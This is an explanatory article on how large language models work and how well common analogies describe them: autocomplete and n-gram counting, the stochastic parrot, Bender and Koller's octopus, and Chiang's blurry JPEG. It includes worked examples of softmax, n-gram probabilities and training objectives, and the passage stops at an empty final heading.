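# Analogies for large language models: autocomplete, parrots, toy models and paper planes, and what they leave out

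## What is a large language model made of, and what do people compare it to?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. An LLM takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a unit of text, usually a word or part of a word). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs.

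Little of this resembles anything in ordinary life, so people who explain it tend to compare it to more familiar things: the autocomplete on a phone, a parrot, a blurry copy of the web, a toy program, a paper plane beside an airliner. Whether a comparison informs or misleads depends a good deal on which part of the system it describes.

### One sentence through a model

*Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, a 2023 primer for general readers by Lee and Trott, uses the unfinished sentence "John wants his bank to cash the" as its example. Software first cuts such a sentence into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. These numbers are only labels, and their size means nothing. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, lists a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens.

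The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token. In Kimi K3, each list has 7,168 numbers. Training sets these numbers, and words with similar meanings end up with similar lists. In Lee and Trott's examples, the words closest to "cat" include "dog", "kitten" and "pet".

Next the lists pass through a stack of layers, 93 in Kimi K3. Each layer multiplies the lists by its own stored numbers, adds up the products and outputs a revised list for every token. It does this in two steps. In the attention step, information moves between tokens, so the list for "his" can draw on the list for "John", and later layers then work with a pronoun already linked to its noun. In the feed-forward step, the layer revises each token's list separately. Karpathy, in *microgpt*, a guide to a 200-line program that trains and runs a tiny LLM, stresses that attention is the only place where earlier tokens can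 affect a later one. The link between "his" and "John" is a simplified example. In a working model it would consist of shifts across thousands of numbers, which people find hard to interpret.

After the last layer, the model converts the list for the final token, "the", into one score for every entry in the vocabulary. A standard formula, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

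*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The values are then all positive and add up to 1. "Check" should be high here and "banana" close to zero. The program picks one token at random according to these probabilities. Developers can divide the scores by a setting called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature below 1 favours the most likely tokens, and one near 0 selects the top token almost every time. The program adds the new token to the end of the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces a token that marks the end.

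### Code, training task and weights

People write the code, which contains the training procedure and sets the architecture. The architecture is the arrangement of mathematical operations, including how many layers there are, how long the lists are, and which numbers are multiplied together. The code can be short, as Karpathy's program shows, but a commercial model needs much more engineering to run quickly for millions of users.

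The basic training task is to predict the next token of a given stretch of text. The penalty for each prediction, called the loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An algorithm then works out whether a small increase in each adjustable number in the network would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the number slightly in the direction that lowers it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (April 2025) puts the number of repetitions in the trillions.

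Those adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters. They start out random, and nobody picks their final values. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers have no idea how to choose a good set in advance. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them to process each token.

Code and weights can vary independently. The same code produces gibberish when the network's weights are random and fluent prose when they are trained. Changing the training text also changes the output without changing the code. Karpathy's program learns to generate first names from a file of first names, but if a user swaps in a file of city names or short poems, it learns to generate those instead.

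Some developers publish the parts separately. The Allen Institute for AI released the code, the training data and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights from successive stages of training, for its family of open models, *Olmo 3* (2025). *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares models before and after their later training, lists three lines of development that start from one Olmo 3 model with 7 billion weights. The developers optimised one for explicit reasoning and one for conversation, and applied only reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and score, to the third. The resulting models share an architecture and differ only in the values of their weights.

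### From pretraining to a product

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code. Older n-gram models performed a similar task by counting which word followed the last few words in a body of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. If a user gives it a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

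Post-training changes the same weights using different material and different targets. Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. They may then train on human preferences between answers, and on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics problems. The order varies by developer. *Represented but misread* records that preference training came before reinforcement learning in OLMo 2 and after it in Apertus 1.5, another open model. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a history of the field, describes how OpenAI used human feedback to make its InstructGPT model follow instructions, then packaged the approach for general users as ChatGPT in November 2022. With o1, which the same history dates to December 2024, OpenAI showed that training a model to write out longer reasoning could improve its results in mathematics and coding. In reinforcement learning,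 the model trains on text it generated itself and the target is a high score, whereas in pretraining the target was to match existing text.

The deployed system that people use combines a trained model with instructions, tools, memory and filters. Karpathy explains that the company's standing instructions, the user's message and the model's reply form one sequence of tokens. Tools let the system run a search or a calculation and add the result to that sequence. SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot launches open-source 'Kimi K2 Thinking' AI with a trillion parameters* (2025) reported that Kimi K3's predecessor could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human intervention. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that by mid-2026 developers were evaluating their flagship models mainly on long tasks that involve many such calls, and much less on single questions.

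### How an analogy works

In *Analogy*, the psychologist Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. People match the parts of a familiar thing to the parts of an unfamiliar one, then carry over whatever else they know about the familiar thing. Gentner calls these additions candidate inferences, and they may be wrong. One test is whether they contradict what a person already knows about the unfamiliar thing, but a newcomer knows too little about it to apply this test well.

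*Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) reports interviews with Michigan residents about their thermostats. One well-educated man, whom Kempton calls Bill, compared the dial to a car's gas pedal. He thought that turning it up further made the system put out more heat. He was partly right, since a higher setting does lead to a warmer house. But in the standard account, the furnace runs at one constant speed and the thermostat only switches it on and off. Turning the dial up high therefore doesn't make a cold room comfortable any sooner, and the room will get too warm unless Bill remembers to turn the dial back down. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held this theory. He also thought it might serve them quite well from day to day, which helps explain how a faulty analogy can last.

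Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, tested whether people reason with an analogy or only borrow its words. Students who knew little physics predicted how the current in a simple circuit would change with two batteries or two resistors, placed in a row or side by side. The seven who consistently pictured electricity as flowing water did better on the batteries than on the resistors, while the eight who consistently pictured a moving crowd did better on the resistors. A resistor is easy to imagine as a gate, and two gates side by side let more people through, just as two resistors side by side let more current through. Someone who thinks of water is apt to see two obstacles and expect less flow.

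The groups were small, but a second experiment, in which the researchers taught students the analogies, had a similar result. Students who had learned the crowd analogy correctly answered 93% of the questions comparing current through side-by-side resistors, against 58% and 70% for students who had learned two versions of the water analogy. So the analogy a person uses can affect which questions they get wrong, even when each analogy is partly sound.

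### The main comparisons

People have compared LLMs to many things. *AI, LLMs and an explosion of metaphors*, an August 2024 post on the blog Making Science Public, sorts the comparisons into fifteen categories with a chatbot's help and adds others from social media, including a fridge full of items and a trained circus bear. In *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (2024), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, begins with the neural network pioneer Terrence Sejnowski, who likened the arrival of LLMs to the sudden appearance of a space alien. She later discussed seven of the most widely used comparisons on the podcast Many Minds (2026).

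The technical terms "learning", "attention", "memory" and "neural network" are also metaphors, as Making Science Public's *Metaphors in AI and genomics going beyond blueprints and parrots* (2026) points out, though specialists have used some of them for so long that they barely register as metaphors. Even a plain account of the mechanism, including the one above, therefore contains comparisons with minds and brains.

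Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) identifies who proposed several of the best-known comparisons. Autocomplete has no known originator. *AI is Like…*, a literature review of AI metaphors and their bearing on policy, groups it with the stochastic parrot under "pattern-matcher".

The last column of the table gives the part of an LLM that each comparison mainly describes. "Code" means the program and its design, "task" means predicting text, and "weights" means whatever training has produced in the network. Two entries fit none of these categories.

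| Comparison | Who made it known, and when | What it mainly describes |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, often "on steroids" | No known originator; common since ChatGPT's release in 2022 | Task |
| Stochastic parrot | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, 2021 | Task |
| Simulator of many characters | Janus, a pseudonymous writer, 2022 | Weights (of a base model) |
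| Blurry JPEG of the web | Ted Chiang, February 2023 | Weights |
| Market or bureaucracy | Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, June 2023 | None of the three: how society processes information |
| Role player | Murray Shanahan and colleagues, 2023 | Weights (as they show in conversation) |
| Mirror | Shannon Vallor, 2024 | None of the three: the people who wrote the training text |
| Tomato plant, which a gardener tends without knowing how it works | Martin Wattenberg, 2025 | Weights |
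| Toy program, or a paper plane beside a full-sized aircraft | Karpathy, February 2026, for the program; online commentators for the plane | Code |

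## Is a language model a kind of autocomplete?

Autocomplete is the closest of these analogies to a literal description. A phone keyboard suggests the next word of a message, and an LLM gives a probability for every possible next token. *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, a lesson from Bergstrom and West's online course about chatbots, calls LLMs autocomplete systems "like the one you use when texting", vastly more powerful but similar in principle. It asks readers to finish a sentence about a horse and a cow that eat their fill of grass and then return home. Most people finish it with "to the barn", and so does ChatGPT.

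Language models and autocomplete clearly share a task, but it is less clear whether they share a method. In 2026, several writers also argued over whether a chatbot still has the same task after post-training.

### Predicting by counting

The simplest form of autocomplete is an n-gram model, which counts what followed the last few words in its training text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give the formula as the count of a word sequence divided by the count of its beginning:

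*P*(next word | previous words) = *C*(previous words + next word) / *C*(previous words)

*C* is the number of times a sequence occurs in the training text. The *n* is the length of the whole sequence, so a 2-gram model uses one previous word and a 5-gram model uses four.

Suppose the training text consists of the three sentences "the cat sat", "the cat ate" and "the dog sat". "Cat" occurs twice and "cat ate" once, so a 2-gram model gives "ate" after "cat" a probability of 1/2. "Dog" occurs once and "dog ate" never, so "ate" after "dog" gets 0. The model multiplies the probabilities of the words to get the probability of a sentence, so a single zero gives the whole sentence a probability of 0. Among sentences that start with "the", "the cat ate" has a probability of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. "The dog ate" has a probability of 1/3 × 0 = 0, even though it is a reasonable sentence, because the training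 text happens not to contain "dog ate".

Real text has many such gaps. Jurafsky and Martin count word pairs in 9,332 sentences from users of a restaurant guide for Berkeley, California. Even among eight words they picked because they go together, including "eat", "Chinese" and "lunch", half of the 64 possible pairs never occur. The usual fix is backoff, which uses the frequency of a shorter sequence when the longer one is missing. In the example, the program would replace the missing "dog ate" with the overall frequency of "ate", which is one word in nine. But "the" accounts for three words in nine, so the model would then give "the dog the" a higher probability than "the dog ate".

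The idea of producing text this way comes from the founding work of information theory, Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon made imitation English by opening a book at random, noting a word, opening the book somewhere else, reading until that word appeared, and noting the word after it. This has the same effect as drawing from a table of word pairs. One result begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Shannon observed that such samples have reasonably good structure over about twice the range that the method takes into account.

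In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used a person instead of the table. His wife guessed a text one letter at a time, and he used the number of guesses she needed to estimate how predictable English is. His estimate was roughly one bit per letter, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry about 4.75 bits. The earlier part of a text therefore greatly narrows down what is likely to come next, and both autocomplete and LLMs depend on this.

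### Why a table is not enough

Longer sequences and more text would not turn an n-gram model into ChatGPT, as Wolfram shows with a counting argument in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023). English has about 40,000 reasonably common words, which makes 1.6 billion possible pairs and some 60 trillion possible triples. Wolfram puts the available text at a few hundred billion words from the web and perhaps another hundred billion from digitised books, so most triples could not appear even once. There are around 10⁹² possible 20-word fragments, more than the number of particles in the universe.

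Storage is a smaller obstacle than Wolfram's figures suggest. Most of those triples are nonsense, such as "of the the", and nobody needs a probability for them. A program can also manage without a full table. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes an index to 5 trillion tokens of text in which a program can look up a sequence of any length in a fraction of a second. A conventional table of 5-token sequences for a collection less than a third that size would take up 28 terabytes. The harder problem, which Jurafsky and Martin stress, is that people keep writing new sentences. A long enough piece of a new sentence has a count of zero in any collection, however large.

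In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) proposed the remedy that LLMs still use, a network that learns a list of numbers for each word while it learns to predict. They argued that a model trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should assign almost as high a probability to "A dog was running in a room", because the words play similar roles. A table of counts treats "cat" and "dog" as unrelated, but a network can give them similar lists, which lead to similar predictions.

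An example with invented numbers shows how this fills the gap in the three-sentence example. Suppose training has given "cat" the list (0.9, 0.1) and "dog" the list (0.8, 0.2). To score "ate" as the next word, the network multiplies the first number by 2 and the second by −1 and adds the results, which gives 1.7 after "cat" and 1.4 after "dog". If "sat" scores 1.5 after "dog", "the" scores −1.4, and there are no other candidates, softmax turns the scores into probabilities of 0.51 for "sat", 0.46 for "ate" and 0.03 for "the". "The dog ate" is now quite likely, although it never occurred in the training text.

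The network needs a large body of text to produce such lists, so that "cat" and "dog" share many neighbouring words and there are too few weights to treat every sequence as a separate case. With only three sentences, long training would push the probability of "ate" after "dog" back towards zero, because that fits the data best.

If "autocomplete" means a table of counts, the comparison is wrong about how an LLM works. It could still be right about the results if counting gave much the same predictions.

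### How close counting comes

Several groups have measured this, but their figures are easy to mix up because some compare counts with human writing and others with a model's predictions.

Liu and colleagues tested their index on human writing. At each point in a document, the program finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in its reference text, then checks what followed there. Searching 360 billion tokens, it gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When the program could match 15 or more preceding tokens, it was right more than three quarters of the time. It was good at completing long words, stock phrases and names once they had begun, but poor at recalling facts, such as which name should come next.

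A score of 47% on this test does not show that LLMs work by lookup, though it is impressive for pure lookup. Liu and colleagues also combined their counts with the predictions of various LLMs, including GPT-J, which had trained on the same text that supplied the counts. Adding the counts closed 12% of the gap between GPT-J's score and perfect prediction. If GPT-J were in effect a compressed table of those counts, adding them should have changed little. The two methods evidently succeeded on different tokens. When the researchers used the combination to write text, the counts sometimes introduced completely irrelevant words, which disrupted the model's later predictions.

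*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compared a model's predictions with those of count-based rules that are more flexible than ordinary n-grams. Each rule uses up to seven previous tokens and can keep a token, ignore it, or treat it as a blank that any token may fill. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule looks up what followed "the", then any word, then "dog". Of the few hundred rules, the best picked the same top token as the model 79% of the time on simple children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia.

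These figures, the highest in favour of the analogy, depend on Nguyen choosing the best rule separately for each token after seeing what the model had predicted. With hundreds of rules to choose from, one will often give the same prediction. A program that always applied the ordinary rule, using the longest match of up to seven tokens, gave the same prediction as the model for 56.7% of tokens in the children's stories. Nguyen therefore says that the rules describe the predictions but don't explain them. The models were also small, with 160 million weights for the stories and 1.4 billion for Wikipedia. Nguyen considers it clear that leading LLMs go well beyond such rules, since writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request takes more than matching tokens against the training text.

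Language models seem to pass through an n-gram stage during training and then partly leave it. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 copies of models saved at different points in training. They tested how well three simple quantities explained the probability each copy gave to a word: how common the word is, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to the words before it. The fit peaked early in training, when these quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variation, depending on the model. The fit then dropped, most of all in the largest models, which had up to 12 billion weights. The larger models were also pulling ahead on standard tests at this stage, which suggests that they had begun to use more complex cues.

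However, the fit never fell below 50% after the first few steps, which supports the analogy. Much of what a model predicts is what simple statistics would also predict. Common words and familiar phrases appear often in the text that the model has to match, so we would expect a good predictor to use them.

The length of the context matters a great deal. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, November 2026) describes "tree-grams", which use a fixed number of tokens, as n-gram models do, but replace the table with trained weights that merge neighbouring tokens step by step. On children's stories, tree-grams predicted about as well as the best available estimate for sequences of up to roughly eight tokens, and far better than methods based on counting. On longer sequences, up to the tested maximum of 32 tokens, they fell behind deep transformers, the type of network behind nearly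 all LLMs. Das and colleagues note that part of this gap may come from imperfect training of the tree-grams. Even 32 tokens is only about two sentences, and people routinely give chatbots whole documents.

In one sense, every LLM is an n-gram model, because it can take in only so many tokens and its next prediction depends on those tokens alone. When *n* is in the hundreds of thousands, as in many current systems, this description is true by definition but almost uninformative, because it covers only the model's input and output and not how the model gets from one to the other.

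### Does a chatbot still predict the next token?

These studies concentrated on pretraining. The stages after pretraining became the subject of a public argument in 2026, when the journalist Kelsey Piper published *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* in *The Argument*. Piper was responding to a June 2025 *Atlantic* article in which Tyler Austin Harper had described AI writing as a series of statistical guesses about the next word.

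Piper's argument rests on a test of the base version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", it continued with "and the first president ever to resign under fire", followed by more invented history. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", it treated the instruction as part of the document and continued with a story about a Mrs. Taylor and an old letter. A current chatbot names Rutherford B. Hayes and attempts the verse. Piper concludes that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are not "simply next-token predictors". She thinks almost all of their intelligent behaviour comes from the training that follows pretraining.

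The demonstration shows what a base model is like, but it doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because GPT-2 is also tiny and old by current standards. Piper partly acknowledges this when she calls it a very weak text predictor. A fairer test would compare a large modern base model with the chatbot developers made from it. Michaelov and colleagues point out that base models can answer questions and produce something like reasoning with the right prompt and no further training. Piper's evidence therefore doesn't fully support her "almost all".

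She also observes that a chatbot can write deliberately surprising text on request, and asks how a system limited to the most likely next token could do that. This argument is weaker, because surprising words are the likely continuation after a request for them. A good enough pure predictor of text would produce them too.

A reader commented on Piper's article that an LLM still predicts tokens however much further training it receives. The reader wrote that later training and the company's hidden instructions only change the probabilities, and that nearly all the information was already in the base model. Parts of this are hard to check because neither side measured how much each stage contributed. The reader's claim and Piper's may not conflict, because a base model could hold most of the knowledge while post-training determines whether a user sees it.

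The central disagreement comes from two meanings of the word "predict". In the first, a predictor is any system that outputs a probability for each possible next token. Every LLM does this at every stage, so the commenter is right in this sense. In the second, a predictor's probabilities estimate which token comes next in some existing text, and can be checked against it. This is true of pretraining and of supervised fine-tuning, which, as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) notes, uses the same next-token objective on example answers. It stops being true when the model is trained with reinforcement learning.

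The two objectives look quite different when written down. To minimise the pretraining loss, developers in effect maximise the average of

log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

where *x* is a piece of existing text and *x*ₜ is its token at position *t*. In reinforcement learning, as *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) sets it out, they maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)], with *y* drawn from the model's own probabilities *p*(*y* | *x*)

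Here *x* is the question, *y* is a complete answer that the model generates, and *r* is the reward, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. E is the average over many such answers. No existing text appears in the second formula. If a model trained this way gives a token a probability of 0.9, that probability is closer to a policy, in which the model chooses the token nine times in ten because doing so has tended to lead to high scores. It is no longer an estimate that nine documents in ten would continue with that token.

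Some training methods combine next-token prediction with rewards. In one technique, called STaR, the model generates many answers, a program discards those that earn no reward, and the model is then trained to predict the next token in the answers that remain. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* instead rewards a model for working out the next segment of an existing document. So "it only predicts the next token" is accurate about the output of every LLM, but it describes the training target of only some stages.

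Bergstrom and West accept part of this. They write that systems that merely predicted text could not simulate conversation so well, and they credit training on human feedback with the difference. They still conclude that because LLMs predict words, they do not reason the way people do. Piper disputes that kind of inference by pointing to tasks the systems complete. While she was writing her article, Claude found, downloaded and ran GPT-2 for her within five minutes. It also repaired her modified video game after reading an error message in a screenshot. Knowing how a phone keyboard suggests words would not lead anyone to expect either result.

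### The job and the mechanism

Scott Alexander thought that the commenters and, to some extent, Piper were arguing about the wrong thing. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he grants that next-token prediction shaped these systems, but he objects that people confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does inside. He describes several levels and claims that humans and AI systems match at each one.

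| Level | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | Companies, which seek profit |
| Learning process | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| What learning produces | A model of the world and ordinary steps of thought | Probably the same |
| Physical detail | Strange patterns of activity across neurons | Strange geometric patterns across the network's numbers |

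Alexander writes that although evolution shaped the human brain for reproduction, a person working on a maths problem is not thinking about sex. Similarly, a network trained to predict tokens need not contain anything like a list of which token tends to follow which.

The core of this argument is sound, and n-gram models illustrate it better than evolution does. Jurafsky and Martin show that the count formula gives the training text the highest probability that a model of its kind can give it, so a table of counts is the best solution to the pretraining task for a program that uses only the last word or two. Pretraining would push such a program toward exactly the 1/2 and the 0 in the cat and dog example. The same task therefore produces a table of counts in one program and something very different in another, and knowing the task is not enough to tell which of these a given system contains.

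So training a model to predict tokens doesn't show that it is only a table of word statistics, or that it really thinks. The same limit applies to the description Piper offers in place of autocomplete, a machine for finding the response that its creators will approve of most. That describes more accurately what the later training rewards, but it still describes the model's task rather than how the model does it.

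The parallel with evolution is weaker. Alexander admits that it is "slightly off", because in his own scheme evolution corresponds to the companies, not to next-token prediction. Also, a person doing maths is not reproducing at that moment, but an LLM doing maths is producing a probability for the next token at every step. Prediction is therefore the form of everything it outputs as well as part of its history. The commenter who said that LLMs predict tokens at every stage was talking about the output. The comparison with evolution does not refute this, but only shows that the claim settles very little.

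The parallel with the brain depends on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors. Alexander says that neuroscientists increasingly regard this as a key organising principle, and he calls it a very close but inexact analogue of next-token training. If the theory is right, prediction is not too simple a process to give rise to a mind. But when Alexander says that people are next-sensation predictors, he treats a leading theory as established fact. One of his readers also objected, in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, that people generate words for a purpose and evaluate them before speaking, and that describing speech as prediction leaves out the motive for speaking.

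Research on reading gives limited support to the comparison between human and machine prediction. People slow down at words they did not expect, so readers seem to anticipate what comes next. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) reports that the models whose probabilities best match people's eye movements are those whose predictions are closest to simple n-gram statistics. Advanced transformers can become so good at predicting words that they match human reading times less well. By this one measure, people resemble autocomplete more than the best LLMs do. But reading time reflects only a small part of what readers do with a sentence, and few would conclude from it that people merely count word sequences. Agreement between an LLM's output and an n-gram table is likewise weak evidence that the LLM merely counts them.

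Another of Alexander's readers summarised his argument as the claim that being a next-token predictor is no evidence either way on whether a system is intelligent, is conscious or has a model of the world. The argument supports this modest claim, but Alexander goes further when he writes that what goes on in both humans and AI systems looks like "good, normal thinking". Showing this takes evidence from inside the network, because no fact about training could establish it. He cites one piece of such evidence, a study in which Anthropic researchers traced how Claude works out where a line of text should break.

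## What did "stochastic parrot" and "blurry JPEG" first claim, and what do they mean now?

Unlike autocomplete, the parrot and the JPEG each come from a published argument, and each argument covered less ground than the phrase does now.

### The parrot paper

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models had become too big. Much of their answer concerned environmental harm. They cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They argued that the people most exposed to climate change, such as those in the Maldives or Sudan, would gain little from ever larger models of English.

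They also objected to the training text. OpenAI had collected GPT-2's text by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering could make the imbalance worse. The developers of one large dataset dropped every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly related to sex, which probably removed many pages written by and for LGBTQ people. Bender and colleagues recommended that developers collect only as much text as they can document.

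The parrot belongs to a separate argument about what happens when people read fluent text that no person wrote. In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. Such errors might be harder to notice in more fluent text. The paper argues that readers are vulnerable because they understand language by guessing what the writer believes and intends, even when there is no writer. It describes a language model as only "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training text, according to probabilities and without reference to meaning. Forms are the visible or audible side of language, such as letters and sounds.

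The arguments about energy use and training data don't depend on this image, because a model that understood every word could still use a lot of electricity and pick up prejudices from Reddit.

In an interview published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender recalled that she and her co-authors thought they were on thin ice with this part of the paper. In 2020 most language models were components of other systems. A speech recogniser, for instance, used one to choose between possible transcriptions, so the message still came from a person. Bender also said the verb "to parrot" is a better source for the metaphor than the bird, which undoubtedly has an inner life. "Stochastic" means random according to probabilities, and Bender uses it to answer the objection that models rarely repeat their training text word for word.

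Just before the parrot sentence, however, the paper makes the stronger claim that a model's text is not grounded in any intention to communicate, any model of the world or any model of the reader's state of mind. Its reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. But n-gram models show that what a network was trained on is not a safe guide to what it contains.

### The octopus

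Bender had made the argument behind the parrot a year earlier, in a paper that, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, won a prize at a leading conference on language technology. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation:

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

*E* is the set of expressions in a language, *I* is the set of things people intend to communicate, and *M* is the set of pairs that match an expression with an intent. One pair might match "Open the window!" with a speaker's wish for someone to open a window. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller argue that a system trained on text alone cannot learn which intents go with them, however much text it gets.

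They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns. In time it can predict how B will reply to A, and it notices which words appear in similar contexts. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

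O manages small talk, because the messages only have to fit together. Next, A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends B instructions and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A is satisfied. Bender and Koller stress that A supplied all the meaning she found in the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks, which are all she has. O has nothing suitable to send, and A would discover the deception if she survived long enough.

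Bender and Koller argue that O could not keep going however much text it had, because people always have new things to say and O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This is the weakest step in the argument, because it assumes that O must either understand or memorise. They had already allowed O to treat similar words alike, which is one way to handle sentences it has never seen, and a system that finds rules can handle many more.

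### What the octopus predicted

Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on the bear example. One of its five replies was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another was to place the sticks over one's head. They also had it continue "Three plus five equals". Four continuations gave seven, six, ten and five, and one gave no number. They concluded that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

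That prediction proved wrong almost at once. GPT-3 came out the same year, and its original version was trained only to predict text. Ted Chiang later reported, in the essay that introduced the blurry JPEG, that GPT-3 almost always added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly. One reader of a 2026 essay on the parrot debate called the claim about "three plus five" a favourite example of how far the sceptics have since moved the goalposts.

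Today's chatbots also give coherent, usable advice about the bear, but they are a less direct test because Bender and Koller exempted systems that learn from more than text alone, as chatbots do in post-training.

The same applies to two stricter tests that Bender and Koller proposed. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing any program's inputs or outputs, and must work out what a program does. In the other, it trains on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photos, and must say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They called both tests ridiculous, and intended them to be, because the training data lacks the information needed to pass them. Developers have since supplied that information by pairing images with text and running the code that models write. Success on such tasks is therefore compatible with the octopus argument, although the argument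 then has little bearing on the products people use.

Bender and Koller acknowledged that a learner could pick up some meaning from code on GitHub, because it includes unit tests, which state what a program should output for a given input. But they argued that the learner's developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret such tests. GPT-3's arithmetic suggests otherwise, since nobody had equipped it to treat the sums in its training text as sums.

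### The blurry JPEG

A JPEG is an image file compressed by discarding detail. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) opens with a photocopier at a German construction company that saved space by storing a single copy of regions that looked alike. When workers copied a floor plan in 2013, the copy showed all three rooms as 14.13 square metres, although two of them measured 21.11 and 17.42. The wrong numbers were sharp, which made the error harder to notice than if they had been blurred.

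Chiang then imagines saving the text of the whole web on a server with one hundredth of the space required. A program could store only the text's statistical regularities and use them to reconstruct the gist of a page on request. The result would resemble ChatGPT, which can summarize a page but seldom quote it exactly. ChatGPT's invented facts, like the photocopier's numbers, would be plausible substitutes for material lost in compression.

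The JPEG analogy explains more than the parrot does, because it accounts for a particular kind of error. It also led Chiang to the harder question of whether good enough compression might amount to understanding. A program could shrink a file of a million arithmetic examples somewhat by storing repeated pieces of text once, but the best method would be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator. The file would then need to hold only the questions, and the calculator could also answer questions that were never in the original file.

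A compressor that stores a list of two-digit sums can't add five-digit numbers, but one that contains a calculator can. Chiang reports that GPT-3's accuracy fell to 10% on five-digit numbers. Most of the sums it got right appeared nowhere on the web, so it was not simply looking them up. But its mistakes suggested that it failed to carry the 1, and he concluded that it had only a superficial approximation of arithmetic.

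The figures only partly fit this explanation. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 55 can be added without carrying. A pupil who never carried would get about 9% of five-digit additions right (0.55 to the fourth power, since carrying matters in four places), which is close to GPT-3's score. But that pupil would get only 55% of two-digit additions right, and GPT-3 got nearly all of them. GPT-3 seems to have used a method that included carrying but broke down on longer numbers, so it was doing more than blurry copying, though it was less reliable than a calculator.

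Chiang wrote that the comparison with lossy compression would no longer apply if models ever produced text good enough to train new models. Saving a JPEG repeatedly makes it worse, so he predicted that OpenAI would try to keep ChatGPT's output out of the training text for GPT-4. Developers now train models on text that models generate, as in reinforcement learning and the STaR technique, and this can produce better models. They usually score or filter the text first, so some of the improvement comes from the checking, and unchecked output could still degrade a model. But by Chiang's test, the analogy mostly no longer applies to systems trained this way.

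Within a week, Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) offered a different compression analogy. It treats everything people have written as one random sample of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice, and generating text adds some back. This fits how a model picks each token at random from its probabilities, and it means an answer needn't be a worse copy of any particular page. The analogy also helps explain errors. Training can remove a date that appears only once in the text as if it were part of the randomness, and the model may replace it with another plausible date.

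### What the word "just" adds

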